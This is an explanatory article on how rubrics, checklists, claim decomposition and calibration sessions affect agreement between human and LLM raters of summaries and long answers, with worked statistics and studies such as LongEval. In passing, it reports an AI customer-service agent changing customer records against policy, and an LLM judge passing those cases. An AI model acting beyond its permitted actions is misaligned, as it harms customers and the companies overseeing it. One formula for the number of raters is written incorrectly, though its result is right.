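# Rubrics, Claim Decomposition and Calibration Sessions: Do They Make Raters of Summaries and Long Answers Agree?

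## Why raters disagree and how agreement is measured

A short script can mark a multiple-choice test but not a 500-word explanation of a medical condition, so evaluators rely on raters to score the summaries and long answers that language models write. Some raters are people and some are LLM judges, which are language models prompted to do the scoring. Two raters of either kind often give the same text different scores. Evaluators try to reduce this disagreement by changing the protocol, the full set of instructions, units, scales and procedures that raters follow. Common changes include written rubrics, yes-or-no checklists, splitting the text into single claims, and practice sessions before the main rating. Whether any of these raises agreement, and whether it does so only by narrowing what the raters judge, depends a good deal on why they disagreed.

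### One answer, two scores

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, asked GPT-3, an early large language model, why people go bald on top of the head but keep the hair on the sides. It answered that follicles on top are more sensitive to a hormone called DHT, and that hair on the sides and back gets less exposure to sun and other environmental factors. A hired expert preferred this to a human-written answer because it covered both hormonal and environmental causes, but added that both answers left out genetics.

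Suppose two competent raters score the GPT-3 answer from 1 to 5, and one gives it a 4 and the other a 2. The first rater may have overlooked the error in the sunlight claim, which reads smoothly but does not explain the pattern, because hair that surgeons transplant from the back of the head to the crown keeps growing there in full sun.

Or the two may have read a criterion differently. If the instructions ask for a "complete" answer, one rater may want both halves of the question covered (why the top, why not the sides), while the other wants every major cause named and marks the answer down for leaving out genetics. They could also agree on every fault and differ only in severity, a rater's general tendency to score low or high. Some of the gap may also reflect real uncertainty about what is right. The human-written answer gave a theory that growth of the skull and muscles tightens a band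 of tissue over the top of the head, and its writer called the matter unsettled. Two people who know the literature well could still disagree about whether a good answer should mention that.

Published taxonomies group the causes of disagreement a little differently. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), which concerns deciding whether one sentence follows from another, lists ambiguous content, underspecified guidelines and differences between annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists data, task and annotator factors, and also separates systematic from random variation. Both place overlooked errors and severity in the annotator category. Separating these two is useful here because a harsh rater is off by roughly the same amount every time, which an analyst can correct for, whereas a missed error can turn up anywhere.

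Xu and colleagues had human specialists in several fields choose the better of two long answers. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. They argue that experts can disagree without any of them having done the job badly, since each has to decide how much completeness, accuracy and readability count towards "better". Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found similar disagreement among five human experts ranking AI-written research reports, who agreed on 55.0% of pairs. One expert's rankings followed their own marks for relevance and coverage, while another's depended heavily on whether the citations supported the claims.

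Much of that disagreement was mild. Agreement rose from 55.0% to 82.9% under a more lenient count of cases where only one of the two experts called a tie. The medical experts in *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024) also disagreed mostly over whether to call a tie, and less often picked opposite winners.

### What each intervention would have the raters do

A rubric is a written set of criteria with descriptions of what meets each. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software framework for LLM judges, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which give one overall score, from analytic rubrics, where raters score each criterion separately. With an analytic rubric, the two raters would score the baldness answer once for accuracy and once for completeness. The entry for completeness might say that a full mark requires all major causes, with one point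 off for each omission. The definition is meant to reduce differences in how the raters interpret the criterion, and the fixed deduction should reduce some of the difference in how harshly they mark.

A checklist is a rubric made of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the answer mention heredity?" or "Does it explain why the sides keep their hair?" Raters can no longer differ in how many points they take off, but a strict rater can still have a higher threshold for answering yes. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), an LLM judge, GPT-5.2, flagged as unsupported 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted. The researchers attributed this to the model applying the category "overstated" more strictly to borderline cases.

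Claim decomposition splits a text into atomic claims, statements small enough to be judged true or false, or supported or unsupported, as a whole. The baldness answer contains at least three: follicles on top are more sensitive to DHT; hair on the sides gets less sun; and the lower exposure helps explain why that hair stays. Each rater has to give a verdict on the third claim, which makes it much harder to skim past, so decomposition mainly helps raters catch errors they would otherwise overlook. It doesn't help them notice that the answer omits genetics, because they check only the claims the answer makes.

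In a calibration session, the two raters would first score a handful of other answers, compare their scores, argue about whether to deduct one point or two for an omission, and agree on how to read the criteria. Then they would rate the baldness answer separately. The session is meant to reduce differences in how the raters interpret the criteria and how severely they score. Adjudication, by contrast, settles a disagreement about a particular item after the raters have scored it, either by discussion or by a further judge.

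None of the four removes real uncertainty. A protocol can let raters record it, as with the "cannot assess" verdict in Rao and Callison-Burch's framework. It can also rule the question out with an instruction such as "ignore disputed theories", but then raters agree only because someone else has made the decision for them.

### The measures

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) point out in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that it is easy to interpret but somewhat overstates agreement, because it doesn't correct for matches that occur by chance. Two raters who chose between two labels by tossing coins, for example, would agree on about half the items.

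Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two raters sort items into categories:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, at that rater's own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement (Dₒ) with the disagreement expected by chance (Dₑ), and equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with ordered or numerical scales, where it counts 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. Geijer and colleagues note that it cannot separate a systematic difference between raters from random scatter.

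For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation comes from differences between the texts rather than from differences between raters or noise. It has several versions, which can give different results. If one rater gives four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a harsher one gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1, percent agreement is zero. The "consistency" version of the intraclass correlation, which is unaffected by a constant offset between raters, is 1, and the "absolute agreement" version is 0.77. Researchers can also report the reliability of a single rater or of the average of several, which is usually higher.

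The spread of raters' scores, measured as a standard deviation or a gap in points, is a cruder measure but often more informative. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 human annotators scored model responses from 1 to 5 after half an hour of training, using a rubric and a reference answer that would score 5. Pairs of annotators still differed by two or more points on about 17% of responses. They tended to agree on poor responses and disagree on good ones. The researchers counted a one-point gap as agreement and excluded the 17% from their analysis, so the remaining labels make the annotators appear to agree more than they did.

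### When one label dominates

Chance correction can give different scores to the same raw agreement, depending on how often the raters say yes. Suppose two raters check 100 atomic claims, answer "yes, supported" or "no", and agree on 88. The table shows the chance-corrected scores for raters who each say yes 90% of the time and for raters who each say yes half the time. Its last column gives a second chance-corrected measure, Gwet's AC1.

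| Each rater says yes | Both yes | Both no | Split | Observed agreement | Chance agreement (kappa) | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 84 | 4 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 50% of the time | 44 | 44 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The raters disagree equally often in both rows, but kappa more than halves. This is the prevalence effect, and it matters a great deal for summaries and long answers because most of their claims are usually fine. *MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case, in which five human annotators checked long answers in a question-answering dataset. On one question, all five gave the same label 98.3% of the time, nearly always "yes", yet Fleiss' kappa was −0.006.

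AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For yes-or-no labels, that term is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of yes answers, and it cannot exceed 0.5. The statistician Kilem Gwet objects that kappa's chance term uses all the ratings, when the aim is to estimate agreement due to chance alone. *Measuring agreement among several raters* repeats this objection. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) show that kappa falls once a label's prevalence passes about 60%, and suggest that using AC1 might always be appropriate.

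That goes too far, because in the first row of the table the two raters agreed on only 4 of the 16 claims that at least one of them marked as unsupported. An evaluator looking for unsupported claims needs to know this, and the kappa of 0.33 shows it better than the AC1 of 0.85. Geijer and colleagues add that the usual verbal grades for kappa ("moderate", "substantial") do not apply to AC1. The two measures can also rank pairs of raters differently. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of human clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder, reports one pair with a kappa of 0.600 and an AC1 of 0.840, and another with a kappa of 0.737 and an AC1 of 0.820.

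This is why researchers commonly report both, ideally next to the raw agreement and the share of each label. Raw agreement alone is hard to interpret. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, the two human annotators agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims, and the researchers considered that high enough to have a single annotator label each further claim. That figure could belong in either row of the table, depending on how many of the 49 claims were supported.

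Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, shows that whether a calibration meeting appears to improve agreement can depend on the measure. Two people, one of them Im, judged whether an AI customer-service agent had complied with company policy in 120 conversations. They agreed on 65.0%. They then met and decided that a conversation complies if its final state does, even if the agent made mistakes and corrected them along the way. Each then judged all 120 again independently. Agreement rose to 74.2% and AC1 rose from 0.315 to 0.595, but kappa fell slightly, from 0.317 to 0.306. Kappa fell because both raters now chose "compliant" more often, which raised the chance agreement that kappa subtracts. Under the new rule, corrected mistakes also no longer counted, so part of the gain probably came from the judgments being easier.

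### Reliability, validity and labels settled afterwards

All the measures so far assess reliability, which is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same items give the same result. Validity is how far a rating measures the quality it is meant to measure. If both raters skim past the sunlight claim and give the baldness answer a 4, they agree perfectly but have both missed the error. Rao and Callison-Burch say of their own framework that consistency "cannot establish construct validity".

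Im's results show that an LLM judge can be consistent but wrong. When the judge read the same conversation twice, it returned the same verdict 98.2% of the time. Yet it passed all 11 of the human-labelled conversations in which the agent had changed a customer's records when policy forbade it.

Only ratings made before raters discuss an item are evidence about reliability, because the discussion is meant to remove disagreement. After the second round, Im's two raters still differed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 conversations. They resolved every difference in a meeting, but Im computed agreement from the original labels. Labels settled by discussion may well be more accurate, but Geijer and colleagues warn that in consensus scoring the more experienced rater can sway the less experienced one.

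### Why evaluators care

Disagreement among people limits how well anyone can test a system, or an LLM judge, against human labels. If two raters agree on 88 claims out of 100, a judge can match only one of them on each of the other 12, so even a flawless judge cannot average more than 94% agreement with the pair. The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study agreed on 55% of comparisons, which puts the ceiling at 77.5%. Their LLM judge matched the experts on 51.6% of comparisons overall, and on 62.4% of those where the experts agreed. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), which used five human labels for every conversation turn, also reports that an LLM judge did better where people agreed more. All five people agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

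Researchers therefore often compare an LLM judge's agreement with humans to the agreement between humans. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users contradict them, an LLM judge reached a kappa of 0.52 with a human expert on one labelling task, while two human experts reached 0.54 with each other. The judge agreed with the expert about as well as a second expert would have. Because the human labels were so noisy, a judge more accurate than either expert could have scored about the same.

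## What splitting, averaging and discussion do to agreement figures

When an evaluator replaces one overall score with 20 yes-or-no verdicts, the raters' scores often move closer together. Some of that improvement may be arithmetic and would appear even if the raters judged no better than before. To work out how much is real, the evaluator needs to know where the variation in the scores comes from. Generalizability theory, which researchers in educational testing developed in the 1960s, gives a way to measure this.

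### Where the variation comes from

Suppose every rater scores every answer once. Each score is then a sum:

score = overall mean + answer effect + rater effect + answer-by-rater effect + residual

The answer effect is the signal. It is the difference between an answer's average score, over all the raters the evaluator might have hired, and the overall mean. The rater effect is the rater's severity. The answer-by-rater effect is one rater's reaction to one answer. For example, someone who cares a lot about citations will give a higher score to a well-cited answer that a colleague finds unreadable. The residual is whatever would not recur if the same rater scored the same answer again, such as the effect of skipping a sentence. If these effects are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores.

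Verhelst (2004), in *Generalizability Theory*, points out that the last two parts can be separated only if the same rater rates the same answer more than once. Scoring several criteria adds a rater-by-criterion effect, and Verhelst reads a large one as a sign that raters interpret the scoring rules differently.

| Part of the variance | Example | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Some answers are better than others | A protocol that asks only easy questions (an unwanted effect) |
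| Rater | One rater marks everything a point lower | Fixed deductions, calibration sessions, subtracting each rater's average |
| Rater by criterion | Two readings of "complete" | Rubric definitions, calibration sessions |
| Answer by rater | One rater weighs citations, another readability | Analytic rubrics with fixed weights, claim decomposition with a fixed rule for combining verdicts |
| Residual | A rater skims past an error | Checklists and claim decomposition |

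Averaging over several raters shrinks every row except the first.

Reliability is the answer variance divided by the answer variance plus error. If the variances are 0.40 for answers, 0.15 for rater severity, 0.25 for answer-by-rater interaction and 0.20 for the residual, one rater's reliability is 0.40. A calibration session that removed every difference in severity would raise it to 0.40/0.85, or 0.47. That gain matters if answers have to reach a pass mark. If every rater scores every answer and the evaluator only wants a ranking, differences in severity don't affect the result, and the ranking's reliability was already 0.47 before the session.

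Severity may also be a small part of the problem. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, attribute 2.4% of the variance in human physicians' verdicts on AI medical answers to differences between physicians, and 81.8% to the residual. In the five countries Verhelst tabulates for PISA, the international school test, the human raters' severity and the raters' interactions with students and questions each accounted for at most 0.25% of the variance in reading scores. He warns that this does not prove high agreement, because unsystematic differences between raters end up in the residual.

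Narrowing what raters judge can reduce the variance between answers, which is the first row of the table. If a new checklist covers only whether an answer is on topic, nearly every answer passes and the raters nearly always agree, but the scores barely vary from answer to answer. Reliability may then stay flat or fall even though the raters differ less. The variance between answers also reflects more than true quality, because if every rater falls for the same plausible error, their shared mistake counts as signal.

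### Averaging over claims

Suppose two raters check the same long answers, each split into 20 claims, and each rater independently marks a random 10% of the claims as wrong. They give the same verdict on 82% of claims purely by chance, so kappa is zero.

Suppose each answer's score is the percentage of its claims that passed. A single verdict, counted as 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. The average of 20 independent verdicts has a standard deviation of 0.3/√20, or about 6.7 points out of 100. The scores therefore cluster around 90, and the two raters' scores are within 10 points of each other on roughly four answers in five. With 80 claims per answer, the standard deviation would drop to 3.4 points and the scores would be even closer, although the raters' verdicts would still be unrelated.

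Real ratings seem to follow this square-root rule fairly closely. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) found that when human annotators judged only half the clauses in a summary, the standard deviation of scores across annotators rose by 30–40%, compared with the 41% the rule predicts.

Averaging does make an answer's score more precise if raters respond to what is in the claims, because it cancels some of their individual slips. But the spread between raters looks the same whether they respond to the claims or not, so it has to be compared with the spread between answers. If the answers' underlying scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, rater noise of 6.7 points gives a reliability of 15²/(15² + 6.7²), or about 0.83. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, the same noise gives 0.36. For the dice-rollers, reliability is zero, which an intraclass correlation on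 the answer scores would show.

Comparing the spread of claim-based scores with the spread of overall ratings on a 100-point scale is risky. Raters can give an overall mark anywhere from 0 to 100, while an average of mostly positive verdicts almost always stays near the top of the scale.

### One error in twenty claims

Splitting can also inflate agreement figures when errors are rare. Suppose exactly one of an answer's 20 claims is wrong. Two raters each catch the error with probability 0.7, independently, and never flag a correct claim. They always agree on the 19 correct claims. They agree on the wrong one if both catch it (0.7² = 0.49) or both miss it (0.3² = 0.09), so the probability that they agree on it is 0.58. Their expected agreement over all 20 claims is (19 + 0.58)/20, or 97.9%.

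But the evaluator may want to know whether the answer is free of error, as a hospital might before showing it to patients. That verdict depends on the one faulty claim, so the raters agree on it only 58% of the time. The claim-level figure is still misleading here after correction for chance. Over many such answers, kappa is about 0.69 for claims and zero for verdicts, because every answer contains an error and the raters miss errors independently.

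With three errors in the answer instead of one, raters now agree slightly more often on the verdict (94.7%) than on the claims (93.7%), because each rater is very likely to catch at least one error. Yet they flag exactly the same set of errors in only about 20% of answers. Whether verdicts or claims show higher agreement depends on how many errors there are and how the protocol turns them into a score. People asked for an overall mark may combine errors by some other rule.

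*BenchBench* (2026) audits test questions written by language models. Two human raters judged whether each of 146 questions had a fatal flaw. They agreed on 97.3% of them, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.32. At least one rater saw a fatal flaw in five questions, and the percentages imply that both did in only one of those five.

In a larger study, *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, human reviewers independently read 2,064 consultation records from English general practices and agreed on 79.4% of them. At least one reviewer saw a missed chance to make a diagnosis in 207 records, but both saw one in only 35 of those (16.9%). Between the first and second halves of the independent reviews, overall agreement rose from 75.6% to 83.3%, while agreement on missed diagnoses fell from 19.8% to 13.2%. The overall figure alone would suggest that the reviewers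 were improving at the task, though the fall in agreement on missed diagnoses is based on few cases and could be noise.

### The alternative of hiring more raters

Any protocol that costs time competes with a simpler remedy, which is to keep the old protocol and average the scores of more people. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts what that would achieve. If one rater has reliability ρ, the average of k raters has reliability

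ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.4, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.67. With five raters it rises to 0.77 and with ten to 0.87, so the gain from each added rater shrinks quickly.

The formula works well on at least one real task. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) paid people to rate how similar the words in each of 353 pairs are, and collected two separate sets of 13 ratings per pair. Single ratings from the two sets agreed with an alpha of 0.574. Averages of 13 ratings agreed with an alpha of 0.940, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts.

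Run backwards, the formula puts a price on a protocol. Suppose a new rubric raises single-rater reliability from 0.4 to 0.6. To get the same result under the old protocol, the evaluator would need

(0.6 × 0.4⁻¹) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 2.25 raters.

If the rubric doubles the time each rater spends, it is slightly better value than hiring. If it triples the time, as claim-by-claim checking of a long answer easily might, then the evaluator would have done better with three raters and the old instructions, at least as far as reliability goes. (Claim-by-claim checking also shows where the errors are, which may be worth paying for.)

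This arithmetic holds only if the added raters are as reliable as the existing ones and make independent errors. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies the formula to five LLM judges from different providers and treats the result as an upper bound because the judges are not interchangeable.

Published figures can also mix up single-rater and averaged reliability. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), the same reviewer scores for three systems had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.443 and an intraclass correlation of 0.888, which the paper labels "excellent". The intraclass correlation is for the average of all the reviewers, and it also ignores constant differences in their severity. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting the single-rater and averaged figures together. *A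 bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) does so, with 0.57 for one blinded rater's overall score and 0.73 for the mean of two. If a study reported 0.57 under an old protocol and 0.73 under a new one, the whole increase could come from averaging two raters instead of using one.

If the aim is to rank AI systems rather than single answers, adding questions may help more than adding raters. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, works through a hypothetical writing test in which students answer essay prompts, and the same calculations apply to language models answering questions. In the example, how well a student does depends much more on the prompt (student-by-prompt variance of 0.15) than on the rater (student-by-rater variance of 0.04). With one prompt and one rater, the reliability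 of the ranking is 0.45. Adding a second rater increases it to 0.52, but adding a second prompt marked by the same rater increases it to 0.59 with the same number of ratings. With only one prompt, no number of raters could push it past 0.63.

Verhelst finds the same pattern in the PISA data. For Australia, he estimates that two raters instead of one would raise the reliability of a ten-question reading test from 0.793 to 0.805, while twenty questions with one rater would raise it to 0.884.

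### Agreement after discussion

Two raters can talk until they have settled every disagreement on 100 answers, and still disagree on 40 of the next 100.

In *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories*, discussion raised agreement from 45% to 88% among human raters classifying published research for a literature review. The paper argues that discussion corrected mistakes and misreadings but left true disagreements in place. That is plausible, and it is a good reason to discuss hard cases before publishing the labels, but it does not make 88% a measure of reliability. Verhelst says joint decisions make a study of rater variance "misleading and useless". In the general-practice review, joint review raised agreement on missed diagnoses to 84.8%, and the authors sensibly marked kappa as not relevant for that stage.

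Agreement after discussion is better evidence when it is measured between groups that talked separately, because no group heard the others. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* had six people look for growth lines in shed milk teeth, first alone and then in three pairs that each had to reach a consensus. Agreement on whether a line was present, measured by AC1, was 0.28 among the six individuals and 0.56 between the three pairs. But each pair pools two people's judgments, which should raise agreement even without discussion. The Spearman-Brown formula, which is only a rough guide for AC1, gives about 0.44 for the average of two raters with a reliability of 0.28. That leaves perhaps 0.12 for discussion, and the confidence interval for the pairs runs from 0.32 to 0.79, so the true effect of discussion could easily be zero.

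Those results would matter to a team that planned to have pairs do all its rating. Most evaluators instead hold one calibration session and then have raters work alone. They need to know whether raters learned a rule they can apply to new texts, and they can only find out by having raters score new texts alone. Im's two raters rated the same conversations again after their meeting, so some of their gain could come from remembering how they had settled particular cases.

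### What a convincing comparison needs

To show that a protocol itself raises agreement, a study should compare it with the old protocol on the same texts, using comparable raters who score independently, and report agreement at the same unit for both. If the raters have trained or talked together, the texts must also be new to them.

Comparing rubrics on the same texts matters because reliability depends on how much the texts differ in quality. A rubric tested on a mixture of excellent and terrible answers will look more reliable than a rubric tested on 50 decent answers, as the jump from 0.36 to 0.83 in the averaging example shows.

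Comparable raters are hard to arrange. Verhelst warns against studying only volunteers or the best and most motivated raters, and says that time allowed, instructions and training should match those of the real rating programme. Randomly assigning raters to protocols evens out most differences between them. Having the same people use both protocols is cheaper, but someone who has checked an answer claim by claim will remember its errors when giving it an overall score. In that design, half the raters should start with each protocol, and no one should score the same answer twice.

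Reporting at the same unit means combining the claim verdicts into a score or verdict for the whole answer, by a rule fixed in advance, and then computing the same coefficient for the same number of raters under both protocols. Claim-level agreement cannot replace this answer-level comparison, but it is also worth reporting, along with how often raters agree on the claims that at least one of them flagged.

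Ratings have to stay independent until the analyst has computed the agreement figures. Dropping the texts on which raters disagreed distorts the figures as much as letting the raters discuss those texts.

Calibration studies most need to test raters on texts they haven't seen. Even then, comparing agreement before and after the session is not quite enough, because people get more consistent with practice. A second group that scores the same practice examples without discussing them would show how much of the gain came from the discussion.

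## Comparisons of whole-text ratings with claim-by-claim judgments

Judging a text piece by piece began as a way to make human ratings of summaries more consistent. Nenkova and Passonneau introduced the Pyramid protocol in 2004 to reduce their subjectivity. Zhang, Wan and colleagues describe its two steps in *QAPyramid* (2024). Experts first break a human-written reference summary into short units of content. Raters then decide whether each unit is present in a machine-written summary. The experts write the units once, and raters can reuse them for every system.

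Pyramid measures salience, which is whether a summary contains the important content of its source. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits the machine-written answer into claims, instead of splitting the reference, and checks each claim against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. It therefore measures whether the answer's claims are true. Most later work on atomic claims takes the same approach.

### The steps

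Suppose an answer states that Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921. A claim-by-claim protocol evaluates it in five steps.

1. Split the sentence into "Einstein published special relativity in 1905" and "he received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921".
2. Make each claim understandable on its own, here by changing "he" to "Einstein".
3. Find evidence for each claim, in the source document for a summary or in an encyclopaedia or web search for an answer.
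4. Judge whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score for the whole text.

Raters can still disagree in the fourth step. The Nobel committee awarded Einstein the 1921 prize in November 1922, so a strict rater will reject the second claim and a lenient one will accept it.

The fifth step can follow different rules. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, fail a short passage if any of its claims fails, but use a kind of average for full responses. They also have their model resolve pronouns before it splits the text into claims, and record relations such as cause and attribution so that splitting doesn't lose them. If the attribution were lost, "the maker says the drug works" could become the claim that the drug works.

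Which faults a rater can catch also depends on which text is split. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with LLM judges only, and measured their accuracy rather than agreement. On questions where half the test answers left out part of the reference, judges that split the answer were 7 to 15 points less accurate than judges that read it whole with a rubric. Judges that split the reference, as Pyramid does, were 12 to 21 points more accurate than the whole-text judges. On answers that repeated common misconceptions, judges that split the answer did at least as well as the whole-text judges.

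### The LongEval experiment

LongEval, by Krishna and colleagues, is the foundational comparison for human raters. They first surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found 44 that used human raters. Raters judged each summary as a whole in 37 of these papers and judged smaller units in 6. Only 12 of the 44 reported agreement between raters, so there was little evidence for either choice.

The experiment used 120 SQuALITY and PubMed summaries, some written by people and some by language models. SQuALITY summaries retell science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, and PubMed summaries are abstracts of biomedical articles. Both kinds average a little over 200 words. Raters judged faithfulness, which is whether the source supports everything in the summary. Three people rated each summary as a whole, and three people marked each of its clauses as supported or not. A summary's clause-based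 score was the percentage of its clauses marked as supported.

The table gives the average standard deviation of the raters' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale. For the last row, the researchers stopped the models from copying long phrases from the source.

| Summaries | Rated whole | Rated by clause |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, copying restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |

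On SQuALITY and on the PubMed summaries with restricted copying, both methods also ranked the systems in the same order. This is some evidence that clause raters and whole-summary raters were measuring roughly the same thing, although with only three systems per dataset, the rankings could have matched by chance.

The two columns differ in their raters and scales as well as in the size of the unit. The whole-summary ratings of SQuALITY came from an earlier study, whose raters had helped to create the dataset and scored from 1 to 100. For PubMed, Krishna and colleagues hired three new people to rate whole summaries on a five-point scale, because they worried that the raters who had judged clauses would be biased. No one in either dataset rated both ways. The five-point scale is also coarse. If each step counts as 25 points out of 100, ratings of 4, 4 and 5 have a standard deviation of about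 12, which is the PubMed average.

### How much of the drop is averaging

Averaging many verdicts brings scores closer together whether or not the raters have read the text, as with the raters in the previous section who marked claims wrong at random. LongEval's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters.

On SQuALITY, all three raters gave the same verdict on 82% of clauses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.74. Together these imply that about 64% of verdicts went one way and 36% the other. Krishna and colleagues count two or three units in a 24-word summary, so a SQuALITY summary probably has 20 or more. For raters who gave random verdicts in those proportions on 20 clauses, the standard deviation of a summary's score would be

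√(0.64 × 0.36 / 20) ≈ 0.11, or 11 points out of 100.

The average spread among three raters would be somewhat lower, between 8 and 10 points depending on the formula, so averaging alone could account for most of the fall from 18.5 to 6.8. The same calculation for PubMed gives 7 to 10 points, compared with the 7.3 and 9.3 in the table, so averaging could account for nearly all of the fall there.

LongEval's headline result can't show whether its raters were guessing, but the paper contains better evidence on that question.

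The most direct evidence is agreement on single clauses, which involves no averaging. The kappa of 0.74 on SQuALITY is high, and neither verdict was rare enough to distort it much. On PubMed it was 0.53, with all three raters agreeing on 74% of clauses. Krishna and colleagues also planted errors in SQuALITY summaries by swapping names or adding negations, and mixed these with an equal number of unaltered summaries. The raters judged 93% of the clauses correctly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. If three raters are each right 93% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their kappa should be about 0.74, so this result gives no sign that the raters made the same mistakes. But a swapped name is easier to catch than a subtle overstatement, and the researchers had hired their clause raters through a test on this same kind of error.

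Krishna and colleagues also repeatedly resampled the raters and recalculated how well human scores correlated with automatic measures of summary quality. On PubMed, the uncertainty in these correlations averaged 0.15 with clause-based scores and 0.35 with whole-summary scores. Squeezing all scores into a narrower range doesn't change a correlation, so averaging can't produce this gain unless the verdicts carry information about the summaries. The clause-based scores were therefore probably more reliable, though some of the improvement could come from having different raters.

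Agreement depends heavily on who does the rating. Krishna and colleagues first gave the planted-error task to workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and accepted only workers with good records. These workers judged 62% of clauses correctly, where 50% is chance, and had a kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience judged 90% correctly and had a kappa of 0.71. Both groups judged single clauses, so short units didn't produce agreement among people who couldn't or wouldn't do the checking.

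### Highlighting the evidence

Raters judging a clause spend much of their effort finding the right passage in a source of several thousand words. It seems plausible that two raters disagree because they looked in different places, and that highlighting the relevant sentences would help. Krishna and colleagues tested this on the planted errors with no highlights, highlights chosen by software, and highlights the researchers chose by hand.

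| Highlights | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa | Median seconds per clause | Seconds per clause, first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 | 115.6 |
| Chosen by software | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 | 84.6 |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 | 60.4 |

The software's highlights did not raise agreement, and if anything kappa was lower with them. They saved time on the first few clauses, but after that raters knew the story well enough to find the relevant passages themselves. In a questionnaire, the raters mostly said they needed to read the whole source anyway. Several found the highlights least useful when a clause was wrong, probably because a false statement often has no matching passage and the rater has to search the source before rejecting it.

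### Disagreement about the split

LongEval's clause raters all judged the same clauses, which the researchers had made by cutting sentences at conjunctions and punctuation. The agreement figures therefore don't reflect disagreement over how to divide the text. If raters divided the text themselves, they could agree on every fact and still give different scores. For an answer with one error, a rater who divides it into eight claims would score it at 87.5%, while one who divides it into 23 would score it at 95.7%.

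The gap between those counts is realistic, at least for language models. Magomere and colleagues compared several automatic splitting methods and found averages of 1.66 to 22.92 claims per input. The highest count came from FActScore's prompt, which tended to produce overlapping claims and trivial ones, such as that a date is a date. Trivial claims are nearly always true, so they raise the average score across claims without adding information about the answer.

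It is hard to write a definition of "atomic" that people can apply, and RoSE, a benchmark built on "atomic content units", acknowledges that it may be impossible. QAPyramid replaces the definition with a procedure. For each verb in the reference summary, a worker writes short question-answer pairs that each capture one relation, such as who did something or what they did it to. "A British firm developed the vaccine" gives two pairs, one for the firm and one for the vaccine. A machine-written summary that mentions that the vaccine took decades to develop, but not who developed it, earns credit for one pair, whereas it would earn nothing under the older protocols. Reference summaries yielded 17 pairs on average, compared with 11 units in RoSE.

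Zhang and colleagues report that two people checking whether each question was valid agreed in 90.7% of cases, and take this as a sign that the procedure is reproducible. This is weak evidence, because both checkers accepted the question in 89.7% of cases, both rejected it in 1%, and they split on the other 9.3%, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.13. The checkers rarely rejected a question, and when one did, the other usually accepted it. One person wrote the pairs for each verb, so the study also doesn't show whether two people would write the same ones.

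The procedure doesn't seem to have made the later judgments more consistent either. Three people judged whether each pair was present in a summary, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74, while earlier studies with looser units reported values between 0.66 and 0.75. The stricter units are still useful because they give credit for partly correct content and people without expert training can write them.

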